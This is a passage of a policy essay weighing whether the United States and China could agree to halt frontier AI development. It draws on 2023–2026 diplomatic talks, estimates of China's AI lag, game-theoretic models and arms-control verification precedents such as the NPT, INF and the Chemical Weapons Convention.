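In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), five researchers at a centre for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai examine Anthropic's June essay in detail. Like many American critics, they attribute much of the proposal to commercial motives. They note that Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, and that Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, five days after publishing the essay. They also point out that the figures Anthropic gave as signs of danger would impress investors.

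Their second complaint, which Americans make less often, is that Anthropic's two rules for military customers mainly protect the American public. The rules forbid mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The researchers cite a report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder why a company that helps American spies attack foreign networks should be trusted when it asks foreign competitors to stop developing frontier AI.

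The Fudan researchers then give three practical reasons to doubt that a pause would work:

- A company could announce a slowdown and keep improving its models internally. Inspection is also getting harder, because in May the Pentagon agreed with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks.
- Models would go through several generations while diplomats negotiated.
- Thousands of start-ups, university laboratories and open-source groups also work on AI, and no agreement could cover them all.

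The first objection is the strongest, and it applies to both countries. The second matters more for a treaty that lists forbidden capabilities than for one that caps training compute, although better algorithms would gradually make a cap less effective too. The third is weak for now, because most small groups cannot afford the thousands of chips that a frontier training run requires.

The researchers conclude that company promises without state enforcement may become tools of geopolitical rivalry, which is an argument for an agreement between governments. But they also conclude that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities", which suggests that no government would sign one. Neither conclusion is official policy, and the same centre was more hopeful about diplomacy in May, when Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for Chinese-American cooperation on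 AI promising.

The article ends with the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June, which required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The researchers suggest, with some sarcasm, that Trump and his commerce secretary had perhaps read the pause proposal closely. The order may have done more than any essay to shape Chinese views, because Beijing can easily see an American limit on AI as a limit on foreigners.

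### How far behind China is

In September Trump said the United States led China in AI by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and added that some people say two years (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He gave no basis for the figure. The research group Epoch AI has found much smaller gaps by comparing models' benchmark scores. Many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so how far open-weight models trail the frontier is another rough guide to the gap.

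| Estimate | Source and date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| A year to two years | Trump, September 2026 | He did not specify |
| About 7 months | Epoch AI, January 2026 | Average delay of the best Chinese models behind the best American ones since 2023 |
| About 3 months | Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average delay of open-weight models behind the best models of any kind |
| About 6 months | Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Time for the nearest Chinese company to catch up if the United States paused alone |
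| "Many years" | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, November 2026 | China's chip industry |

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. Epoch AI's estimates cover only models that the public can use, and American companies have stronger ones that the public can't. Anthropic, for example, at first gave its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations. A country whose current models are close behind can also be much further behind in its ability to build the next ones. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Joe Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of top Chinese laboratories complain of too little computing power, and that some say they may never catch up. Chinese companies are also short of money. In May 2026 OpenAI was worth nearly $800 billion, while leading listed Chinese AI companies were worth about $20 billion.

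Part of China's progress may also depend on the leader in AI continuing to advance, which is an assumption in Gan's model. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said the practice was common.

### What a freeze offers the country behind

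A freeze would keep China in second place but stop the United States from pulling further ahead. Whether that is good for China depends on how likely it thinks it is to win the race and how dangerous it thinks AI is.

The worked example from game theory can show this with two changes. Suppose that a freeze is worth −3 to the country behind, because it stays behind, and 3 to the leader. Suppose also that the country behind wins an open race with probability w instead of 50%. Racing is then worth 20w − 10 − 100p to it, where p is the probability of catastrophe, so it prefers the freeze if

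w < 0.35 + 5p

When p is 2%, the country that is behind accepts a freeze if it thinks its chance of winning is below 45%. The threshold rises to 60% when p is 5%, and above 13% the country accepts even if it is sure to win. The leader accepts if it thinks its own chance of winning is below 0.65 + 5p, which is 75% when p is 2%.

At p = 2%, both countries accept a freeze if they agree that the one behind has between a 25% and a 45% chance of winning. Optimism can easily prevent agreement. If Washington thinks it has an 80% chance of winning and Beijing thinks its own chance is 50%, both refuse. The payoffs are only illustrative, but they show why a clear and stable American lead could give China more reason to accept a freeze and the United States less.

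Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see several AI races rather than one, and care most about spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy. Much of this work could continue under the MIRI draft, so a halt might harm China less than the United States. Remler doubts that China is in second place by strategic choice. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says some people in American AI suspect that China's focus on applications is a "fake out" to hide a secret programme.

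Even if Kennedy is right, Beijing would find it hard to accept the MIRI draft's limits on advances in chip manufacturing. China is trying to build its own chip industry so that it no longer depends on American permission, and the limits would halt that industry's progress while it was still far behind. Chinese negotiators would probably resist them more than the limit on training runs.

### The talks since 2023

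| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | To start government talks on AI | Any limit on AI |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Nothing of substance | Loss of control, and American chip controls |
| Lima, November 2024 | That humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Any means of checking |
| Beijing, May 2026 | To hold a government dialogue on AI, by China's account | Limits, inspections and a definite agenda |
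| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for AI incidents | A definition of an incident; any slowdown |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | That humans will take part in military decisions, by the American account | What "minimum guardrails" would contain |

The Geneva talks are the most informative of these about the prospects for a halt, because the Americans raised the danger that a halt is meant to prevent. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap".

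In Lima six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The accord was narrower than some summaries suggest, because it does not keep AI out of early warning, targeting or the rest of the command system. It was also easy to agree to, since neither leader wanted a machine to start a nuclear war. Sullivan valued it as proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI, and urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue. By his account, the administration showed little interest until the spring of 2026, when Mythos's ability to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

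The Chinese and American accounts of the Beijing summit in May barely overlap on AI. Guo announced that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. Bessent did confirm that talks would start, and described a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (The Straits Times' *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). That aim suits both governments because it restricts terrorists and criminals while leaving the two states free to continue developing such models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* found a similar mismatch across the whole summit, with Washington publicizing deals while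 Beijing promoted a doctrine.

In September the American and Chinese texts finally came close to matching. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the main difference is that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese wrote "AI". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, while the Chinese Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects" the American wording.

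The incident channel could matter in an emergency. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says that if AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese or American infrastructure, neither government would have a clear way to assure the other that the breach was not a deliberate attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

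Channels of this kind also tend to fail when relations are worst. China suspended a military hotline in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Inspections under a halt would face the same risk, and suspending them would do more harm, because if a government blocked inspectors for a year over Taiwan, nobody could check its data centres during that time.

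Trump's remarks about the Washington summit are hard to reconcile. Before it, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*). Afterwards, he told reporters that the Chinese "want to stop our progress" because the United States was ahead, and that a country in the lead does not "open it up" to the other. A halt would require the United States to open up, at least to inspectors, so American secrecy is now as clear an obstacle as Chinese secrecy.

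### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

Trump's reported account of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November describes a shared opinion about AI, not the agreement on "minimum guardrails" that headlines announced. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he told NBC that the two men agreed that they shared a strong interest in the subject and thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but had not discussed what those would be. The article appears to be a translation, so his exact words are uncertain.

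In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention guardrails, and the action plan that the leaders agreed to draw up is for relations between the two countries in general. EconoTimes also found no specific safety mechanism in the Foreign Ministry's account.

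Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would extend the Lima accord well beyond nuclear weapons, though the word "major" could exempt almost any smaller operation. The Chinese account does not mention the agreement, so until Beijing confirms it, Bessent's statement is best treated as an American report of a conversation.

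The two countries remained in dispute over chips throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). China has raised chip controls in AI talks since Geneva, so it would probably demand some relief from them as one condition of agreeing to a halt.

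Earlier in November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. This modest step may be the most useful one for a future halt, because officials who had compared methods would find it easier to agree on what a dangerous model looks like. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to approve such talks, but Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The leaders plan to meet again in Miami in December.

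### What unofficial experts have agreed

Track-two talks, in which experts from rival countries meet outside formal diplomacy, have gone much further. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The participants' statement set out red lines, including that no AI should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They also asked governments to register training runs above a threshold.

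Registration and a ban on unsupervised self-improvement would be two of the main parts of an enforced halt. The statement shows that prominent Chinese scientists can support such ideas in public. It is much weaker evidence of the government's views, since its delegates in Geneva two months later treated runaway AI as a theoretical problem. Scientists in such meetings do not have to consider chip controls, Taiwan or China's economic growth. Their agreement would become useful if the leaders decided to seek a halt, because negotiators would have a text that experts from both countries had already accepted.

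### Whether China would sign and cheat

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, argue that China strongly favors international arms control for AI. They say this is because China intends to cheat, knowing that courts and laws would make Americans comply, and because it gains whenever the leading country slows down. They put the chance that a treaty would really limit frontier work in autocratic states at "essentially zero".

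They offer no direct evidence of Chinese intentions, relying instead on comparisons with Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union, and on China's record in trade agreements. The talks also count against their premise, because a government that wanted a treaty in order to cheat on it would presumably ask for one, or at least welcome an American offer to discuss limits. In Geneva the Chinese did the opposite, and Li's proposed organisation is about sharing AI rather than restricting it.

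Xi's 2015 promise to Barack Obama that China would not steal trade secrets online for commercial gain better supports their suspicion. Security companies saw Chinese intrusions fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The agreement had no inspectors or agreed penalties. It suggests that an unverified promise to stop training frontier models would not last, but it does not show what China would do if inspectors were present and the United States would resume training immediately if China cheated.

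Dodge and Hochberg are more convincing when they contrast the two political systems. An American company that broke a treaty would have to worry about journalists, courts and employees who resign in public. A secret programme run by the Chinese state would face fewer of these risks. The United States would therefore learn more from equal inspections than China would, which is a good reason for Washington to want them and for Beijing to resist.

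Beijing also has evidence for the opposite worry, that the United States would break out of a halt. It could do so faster than China because it starts closer to superintelligence and owns more chips. American companies already use powerful models that the public cannot see, and the Fudan researchers observe that some of their work is moving onto classified networks. The United States also withdrew from its nuclear deal with Iran. Dodge and Hochberg themselves recommend that Washington deny AI capability to China "as broadly as possible" while advancing as fast as it can. A Chinese official who took that advice as American policy would doubt that the United States meant to honor any treaty.

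Either suspicion could prevent a halt even if it were false, as the stag hunt shows. Overcoming both would probably take an agreement that let each country verify for itself that the other had stopped, and that worked equally well against cheating by the United States or China.

### Local governments and companies

China might also break a treaty without its leaders intending to. Local officials gain from investment and growth, and companies short of computing power would gain much from an undeclared cluster. A Reuters review of more than fifty public tender documents, cited by Dodge and Hochberg, found that at least eleven Chinese organisations had sought restricted American chips through cloud services. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese groups of distilling American models on an industrial scale, but it did not claim that Beijing had approved.

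China's ban on bitcoin mining required officials to find and close buildings full of computers, as an AI halt would. Beijing ordered a crackdown in May 2021. According to University of Cambridge data, the country's share of world mining fell to zero that summer but returned to about a fifth by early 2022. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former Communist Party chief of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. He had supported a large mining company and had officials falsify electricity statistics to conceal it.

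Frontier training would be harder to hide than bitcoin mining, which people can do with a few machines in a shed. A local government could not easily conceal tens of thousands of linked chips from the central government, and Xiao's sentence shows how severely Beijing can punish those who try. But the MIRI draft requires countries to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and the bitcoin ban suggests that China would miss many clusters of about that size even if it searched in good faith.

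Foreign inspectors who found a hidden data centre would have to judge whether Beijing had known about it. In Gan's model any discovery ends the agreement, which would be disastrous if a provincial official had hidden the site from everyone, including Beijing. A workable treaty would need to give the central government a short time to close such a site and hand over its records before any penalty applied. The same rule would need to apply to the United States, because companies and state governments could hide data centres from Washington too.

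## What arms-control treaties show about rivals accepting inspectors

Rival powers have let each other's inspectors into missile bases, chemical plants and nuclear facilities. But such access has been rare and has usually taken years to negotiate, and inspectors have mostly used it to count objects at sites the host had declared. Under an AI halt, they would also have to find out what computers were doing and whether a country had hidden some of them.

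The table covers six cases, two of them clear failures. It includes the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because that agreement restrained a profitable civilian industry, as an AI halt would.

| Agreement | What it limited | Time to agree | What inspectors could see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous atomic work | Never agreed | Almost everything, had it passed | Failed |
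| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear weapons in all but five member states | About three years, and more for the inspection terms | Declared nuclear sites; since 1997 almost any site, in countries that consent | No member known to have built a bomb, though North Korea did after leaving |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | About three years | Nothing | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
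| INF, 1987, and START, 1991 and 2010 | American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear missiles; START also covered bombers | Seven years for INF, nine for the first START, one for New START | Declared bases and a few factory gates | Mostly held, but all have ended |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | All chemical weapons | Over a decade | Declared stocks and chemical plants; in principle any site | Members destroyed all declared stocks; a few states cheated |
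| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone-damaging chemicals | Nine months | Nothing; governments report their own figures | Almost complete success |

### The two failures

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch told a new United Nations commission that the world faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He proposed an international authority that would own or control uranium mines and dangerous atomic plants everywhere. An earlier American report had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but Baruch added penalties that no Security Council member could veto.

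The Baruch Plan asked much more of Moscow than of Washington at the start. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own bomb project, while the United States kept its weapons until the controls were working. *you need to know about the baruch plan* calls the American side of the bargain a "pinky promise". Moscow wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. The two sides negotiated until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the United Nations dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952.

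In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude from this history that even radical proposals can become official policy when a technology is disruptive enough. The Baruch Plan became official policy but still failed, largely over who would give up what first. An AI halt would avoid some of this difficulty, because the United States and China would stop on the same day. But the United States would still own the best models, and China would have only American assurances and whatever inspectors could see to show that those models weren't being used to build better ones.

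The Biological Weapons Convention was much easier to agree to. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, and both superpowers had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The negotiators left out inspections. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

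The treaty therefore left Moscow with a disarmed rival and cover for its own weapons work. Governments later spent six years trying to add inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American drug companies had lobbied against inspections because they feared losing trade secrets. AI companies would have the same fear and more money to spend on lobbying.

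### Inspectors in nuclear plants and missile bases

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is openly unequal. Five countries may keep nuclear weapons, and the other members promise never to acquire them. In return, those members get help with civilian nuclear power, some assurance that their neighbours are not building bombs, and a promise of disarmament talks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, and it had existed for more than a decade before governments agreed on the standard terms for them.

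*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors weigh and sample nuclear material, compare it with the operator's accounts, and leave cameras and seals behind. For the most sensitive material, they aim for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion. They visit every month, every three months or every year, depending on how quickly a country could turn the material into a bomb. Gan's response window is based on the same reasoning, but a country that began a forbidden training run might need more frequent visits.

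The original inspection system covered only declared sites, and it missed secret ones built by Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. After Iraq came close to building a bomb in the early 1990s, the IAEA drew up a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location at 24 hours' notice. Over half of the treaty's non-nuclear members have accepted it. But the agency depends on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look, and in 2021 it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with the stronger agreement had undeclared activity. Baker counts seven members that pursued nuclear weapons, none of which had a bomb while still in the treaty.

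The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846, but the treaty removed American missiles that could have hit Soviet targets within minutes. It also removed a similar threat to Western Europe. Inspectors watched the gates of a missile plant in each country and could weigh or x-ray large vehicles leaving it.

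Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew from the treaty. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was good enough, since satellites and other intelligence found the missile. But the discovery did not persuade Russia to give it up.

The START treaties covered the long-range missiles and bombers on which the United States and Russia relied most. Each side told the other where its weapons were, and inspectors went to declared bases to check. Under New START, they could count the warheads on a chosen missile. Each government knew more reliably what forces the other had, so it had less need to plan for the worst. Neither seems to have exceeded the main limits by much, although Baker points out that this leaves the system untested against a determined attempt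 to cheat.

### How New START ended

Inspections under New START stopped years before the treaty's limits expired. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that the two countries suspended inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed them. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, saying he could not admit American inspectors while Washington wanted Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, though both sides said they were still keeping to the limits.

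Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired. Trump, who had called the treaty a "bad deal", ignored the offer and said he wanted a new treaty that included China. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in over half a century no treaty limited the two largest nuclear arsenals.

Nothing has replaced it. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports only a pledge to talk about reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so China wants them to make deep cuts before it accepts any limit.

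Satellites could still watch Russian missile silos after the inspectors left, and a large build-up would have taken years. In Gan's example, though, a cheat on an AI agreement needs at most 12 months to catch up, so an interruption as long as New START's could defeat the agreement even if it began for an innocent reason. A treaty would need a rule for when inspectors cannot travel, such as an automatic shutdown of the largest data centres.

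### Chemical weapons and the ozone layer

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial plants that handle listed chemicals, and they have watched members destroy their declared stocks. The United States had destroyed the last of these stocks by July 2023. The United States and Russia gave up ageing weapons that were dangerous to store and of little military use. Membership also spared chemical companies the trade restrictions that the treaty imposes on non-members. Some members still broke the treaty, including Syria, which used chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

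Under the chemical weapons treaty, a member may demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Under the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has not entered into force, 30 of 51 council members would have to approve a visit. The MIRI draft is weaker than either because it lets the suspected country veto a visit. Adopting the chemical treaty's rule would remove that veto, although the draft's two-member council would first need more members. But governments may still be reluctant to make accusations. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), nobody has ever carried out a challenge inspection.

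The Montreal Protocol has no inspectors. Governments report how much of each controlled chemical they produce and trade, and scientists can check the totals by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018, scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell.

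The Montreal Protocol also had unusually good terms for the companies and countries that had to comply. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, came to support international limits in 1986 and could expect to sell substitutes. Poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1991, money from a special fund. Countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. Members have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. An AI halt could copy the fund and the trade restrictions, but Nvidia and OpenAI have no equally profitable substitute to sell.

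### Why governments accept or refuse inspectors

Rivals seldom invite inspectors, even when an arms race is expensive and inspections could prevent cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) attributes this to a conflict between transparency and security. An inspector who can confirm that a base contains no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it. If the access needed to reassure one side makes the other too vulnerable, no agreement is possible, even though it would save both sides money.

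They begin with a deal that has no inspectors, in which each side relies on its own spies and satellites. The deal can last if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war, and λ is the chance that a cheat finishes its new weapons in a given period. τ is the chance that the rival notices an unfinished attempt. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapons than if caught and punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is how much weight the countries give to the next period. The left side is the cheat's expected loss when its rival finds out, and the right side is its expected gain.

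Suppose, for illustration, that S is 10, G is 20, k is 0.5 and the countries barely discount the future. If a country that cheats has a 10% chance of finishing in each period, a 6% chance of being noticed is enough to deter it. If it has a 30% chance of finishing, deterring it takes a 36% chance of being noticed. Spies and satellites may therefore be enough to deter cheating when a technology takes a long time to develop, but fall far short when it can be finished quickly.

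Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, because a shipyard could not hide a hull that took years to build. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, which a country could expand quickly from its civilian factories and workforce. Inspections might have solved that problem, but Britain refused them, partly because the Admiralty wanted to hide how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

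The INF talks show how negotiators can make inspections less dangerous. The Americans first proposed visits to any missile site at any time. The Soviets refused, and the Americans eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and radar. Negotiators then settled on more limited visits and a sensor at the factory gate, which could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet political leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect the country.

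AI data centres seem closer to the first American proposal than to the sensor. Inspectors with continuous physical access might steal a model, learn what the armed forces use it for, or help plan an attack on the building. The last worry is explicit in the MIRI draft, in which Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated partly so that other countries can disable them if necessary. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, but they also had submarines hidden at sea. The first START treaty let either side suspend inspections while it dispersed its forces, whereas a country cannot disperse a large data centre in a crisis.

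An equivalent of the INF sensor would let inspectors learn only whether chips were training a forbidden model. Coe and Vaynman also suggest neutral inspectors who report only whether a country is complying. Both sides would have to believe the inspectors were neutral, and American spying through the UN inspections in Iraq has made that harder.

Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval inside a rival country can open the way to intrusive inspections. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in an agreement. When a new leader or a domestic crisis in the rival country makes it less sure, a deal becomes worth trying, but only with strong protection against cheating. In 1986, Soviet advisers studied Ronald Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the midterm elections, while American officials wondered whether Mikhail Gorbachev was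 sincere. The two countries signed the INF Treaty a year later.

Trump's party has also just lost midterm elections, and he has spoken somewhat more favorably about guardrails. Under Vaynman's theory, these changes could make Beijing less certain of what he would do, and so more willing to test him. But nothing comparable has happened in China to make Washington doubt its assumptions about Xi, who has led the country since 2012.

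### The conditions that recur

Rivals accept limits more easily when they are roughly equal in strength, or when the weaker side gets something in return for staying behind. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when it had no bomb and agreed to limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when it had nearly caught up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries benefits in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty required unequal cuts but left both sides with none of the missiles it covered. An AI halt would leave China behind for as long as it lasted. China has refused to limit its nuclear arsenal, which is much smaller than its rivals', and might respond to a proposed halt the same way, although it is far closer to the United States in AI than in warheads.

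Inspectors also need something to count, such as missiles, warheads or kilograms of plutonium. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI will cause harm. A halt defined by computing power would therefore be easier to inspect than one defined by dangerous capabilities, because inspectors can count chips. But a chip would be legal or illegal depending on the program it is running, whereas a missile of a banned type is illegal even if nobody launches it.

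Governments mostly gave up weapons they could do without. The United States still had nuclear weapons when Nixon renounced biological ones, and even New START left each side with over a thousand deployed warheads. AI meets this condition least well today, since both Washington and Beijing see it as central to military power. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which has long been sceptical of arms control, mocks the assumption that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. That objection would stop applying only if leaders came to believe, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that building a superintelligence would be suicide.

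Giving up a technology is a smaller sacrifice when a substitute exists. The AI that would stay legal under the MIRI draft would give users, including armed forces, a partial substitute, but it would not give developers and investors one. The sacrifice would therefore be smaller than that of a country that gives up a whole class of weapons, but larger than that of DuPont, which could replace one product with another.

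Side payments are probably the easiest condition to arrange. The United States could relax its chip controls, and both powers could offer smaller countries access to AI services. But these benefits could help a recipient cheat. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Renting out supervised computing power would be safer than supplying chips.

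A government's fear of the weapon also matters. According to Finke, states accepted unprecedented IAEA inspections because they believed nuclear war would be intolerable. He cites a report that John F. Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Finke assumes that states negotiating over AI would be about as worried as Kennedy was. That is reasonable for a study of what such a treaty should contain, but much of the political problem is whether governments would be that worried.

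### What so few cases can prove

Vaynman counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Nobody can estimate from six well-known cases how often rivals accept inspectors, let alone how likely they are to do so for AI, because successes attract more attention and the agreements that governments considered but never proposed are hard to list.

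The cases also don't show how much each condition mattered on its own. The Montreal Protocol had substitutes and side payments and didn't weaken any country's military, so it doesn't show whether two of these three conditions would have been enough. With at least five possible causes and only six cases, almost any theory can be made to fit the cases.

Arms-control treaties show that great powers can agree to let foreign inspectors near their most important weapons, as the United States and Russia did for years. They also show that a signed promise does not guarantee compliance. The Soviet Union had one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history while it belonged to a treaty banning such weapons.

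The good record of the best inspection systems also deserves some caution. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear systems have had no known major failures, but they have faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating. If there were three, a system that catches only half of all attempts would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching them all. The record also leaves out any violations that were never discovered.

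### Where AI differs

Most of the nuclear treaties limited finished weapons, or material that could soon be made into them, and left scientists free to study physics. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn raises this as an objection to a pause. The objection is only partly right, because the biological and chemical treaties ban development as well as possession, and test bans stop some of the experiments that weapon designers need. But it is a strong objection to the parts of the MIRI draft that restrict research.

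The closest precedent for policing research is the Biological Weapons Convention, and it is discouraging. Soviet scientists could pass off weapons work as research on vaccines or pesticides. A secret group working on better algorithms would need fewer buildings and could describe its work as ordinary computer science. Scher and colleagues argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and reward whistleblowers. That might work in the United States, but exposing the Soviet program took a defector, 17 years after the treaty was signed.

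Negotiators could limit only what they can check. The 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could similarly cover large training runs and leave out small experiments, which would make it easier to sign. But this omission would matter more as algorithms improved.

AI also has far more civilian uses than missiles do. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that cooperation depends on how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian use and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Cooperation is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is everywhere, because inspectors then need a great deal of access and see many unrelated secrets. AI fits that description well. A halt would avoid one part of the problem by banning both civilian and military training, so inspectors would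 not need to determine what a large training run is for. But companies would also lose the commercial benefits of that training, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep building reactors.

In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir accepts nuclear arms control as a model for red lines and crisis channels but not for enforcement, because AI depends on data, algorithms and talent spread across the world. He prefers limits that each country would want to keep regardless of what its rivals do, such as human control over lethal force. That makes them more feasible, but they would do nothing to stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

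### The Council on Foreign Relations list, and the replies

Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, lists five obstacles to AI arms control. He takes four from Anthropic's June essay and adds China as the fifth. The Council on Foreign Relations published the article but takes no position of its own.

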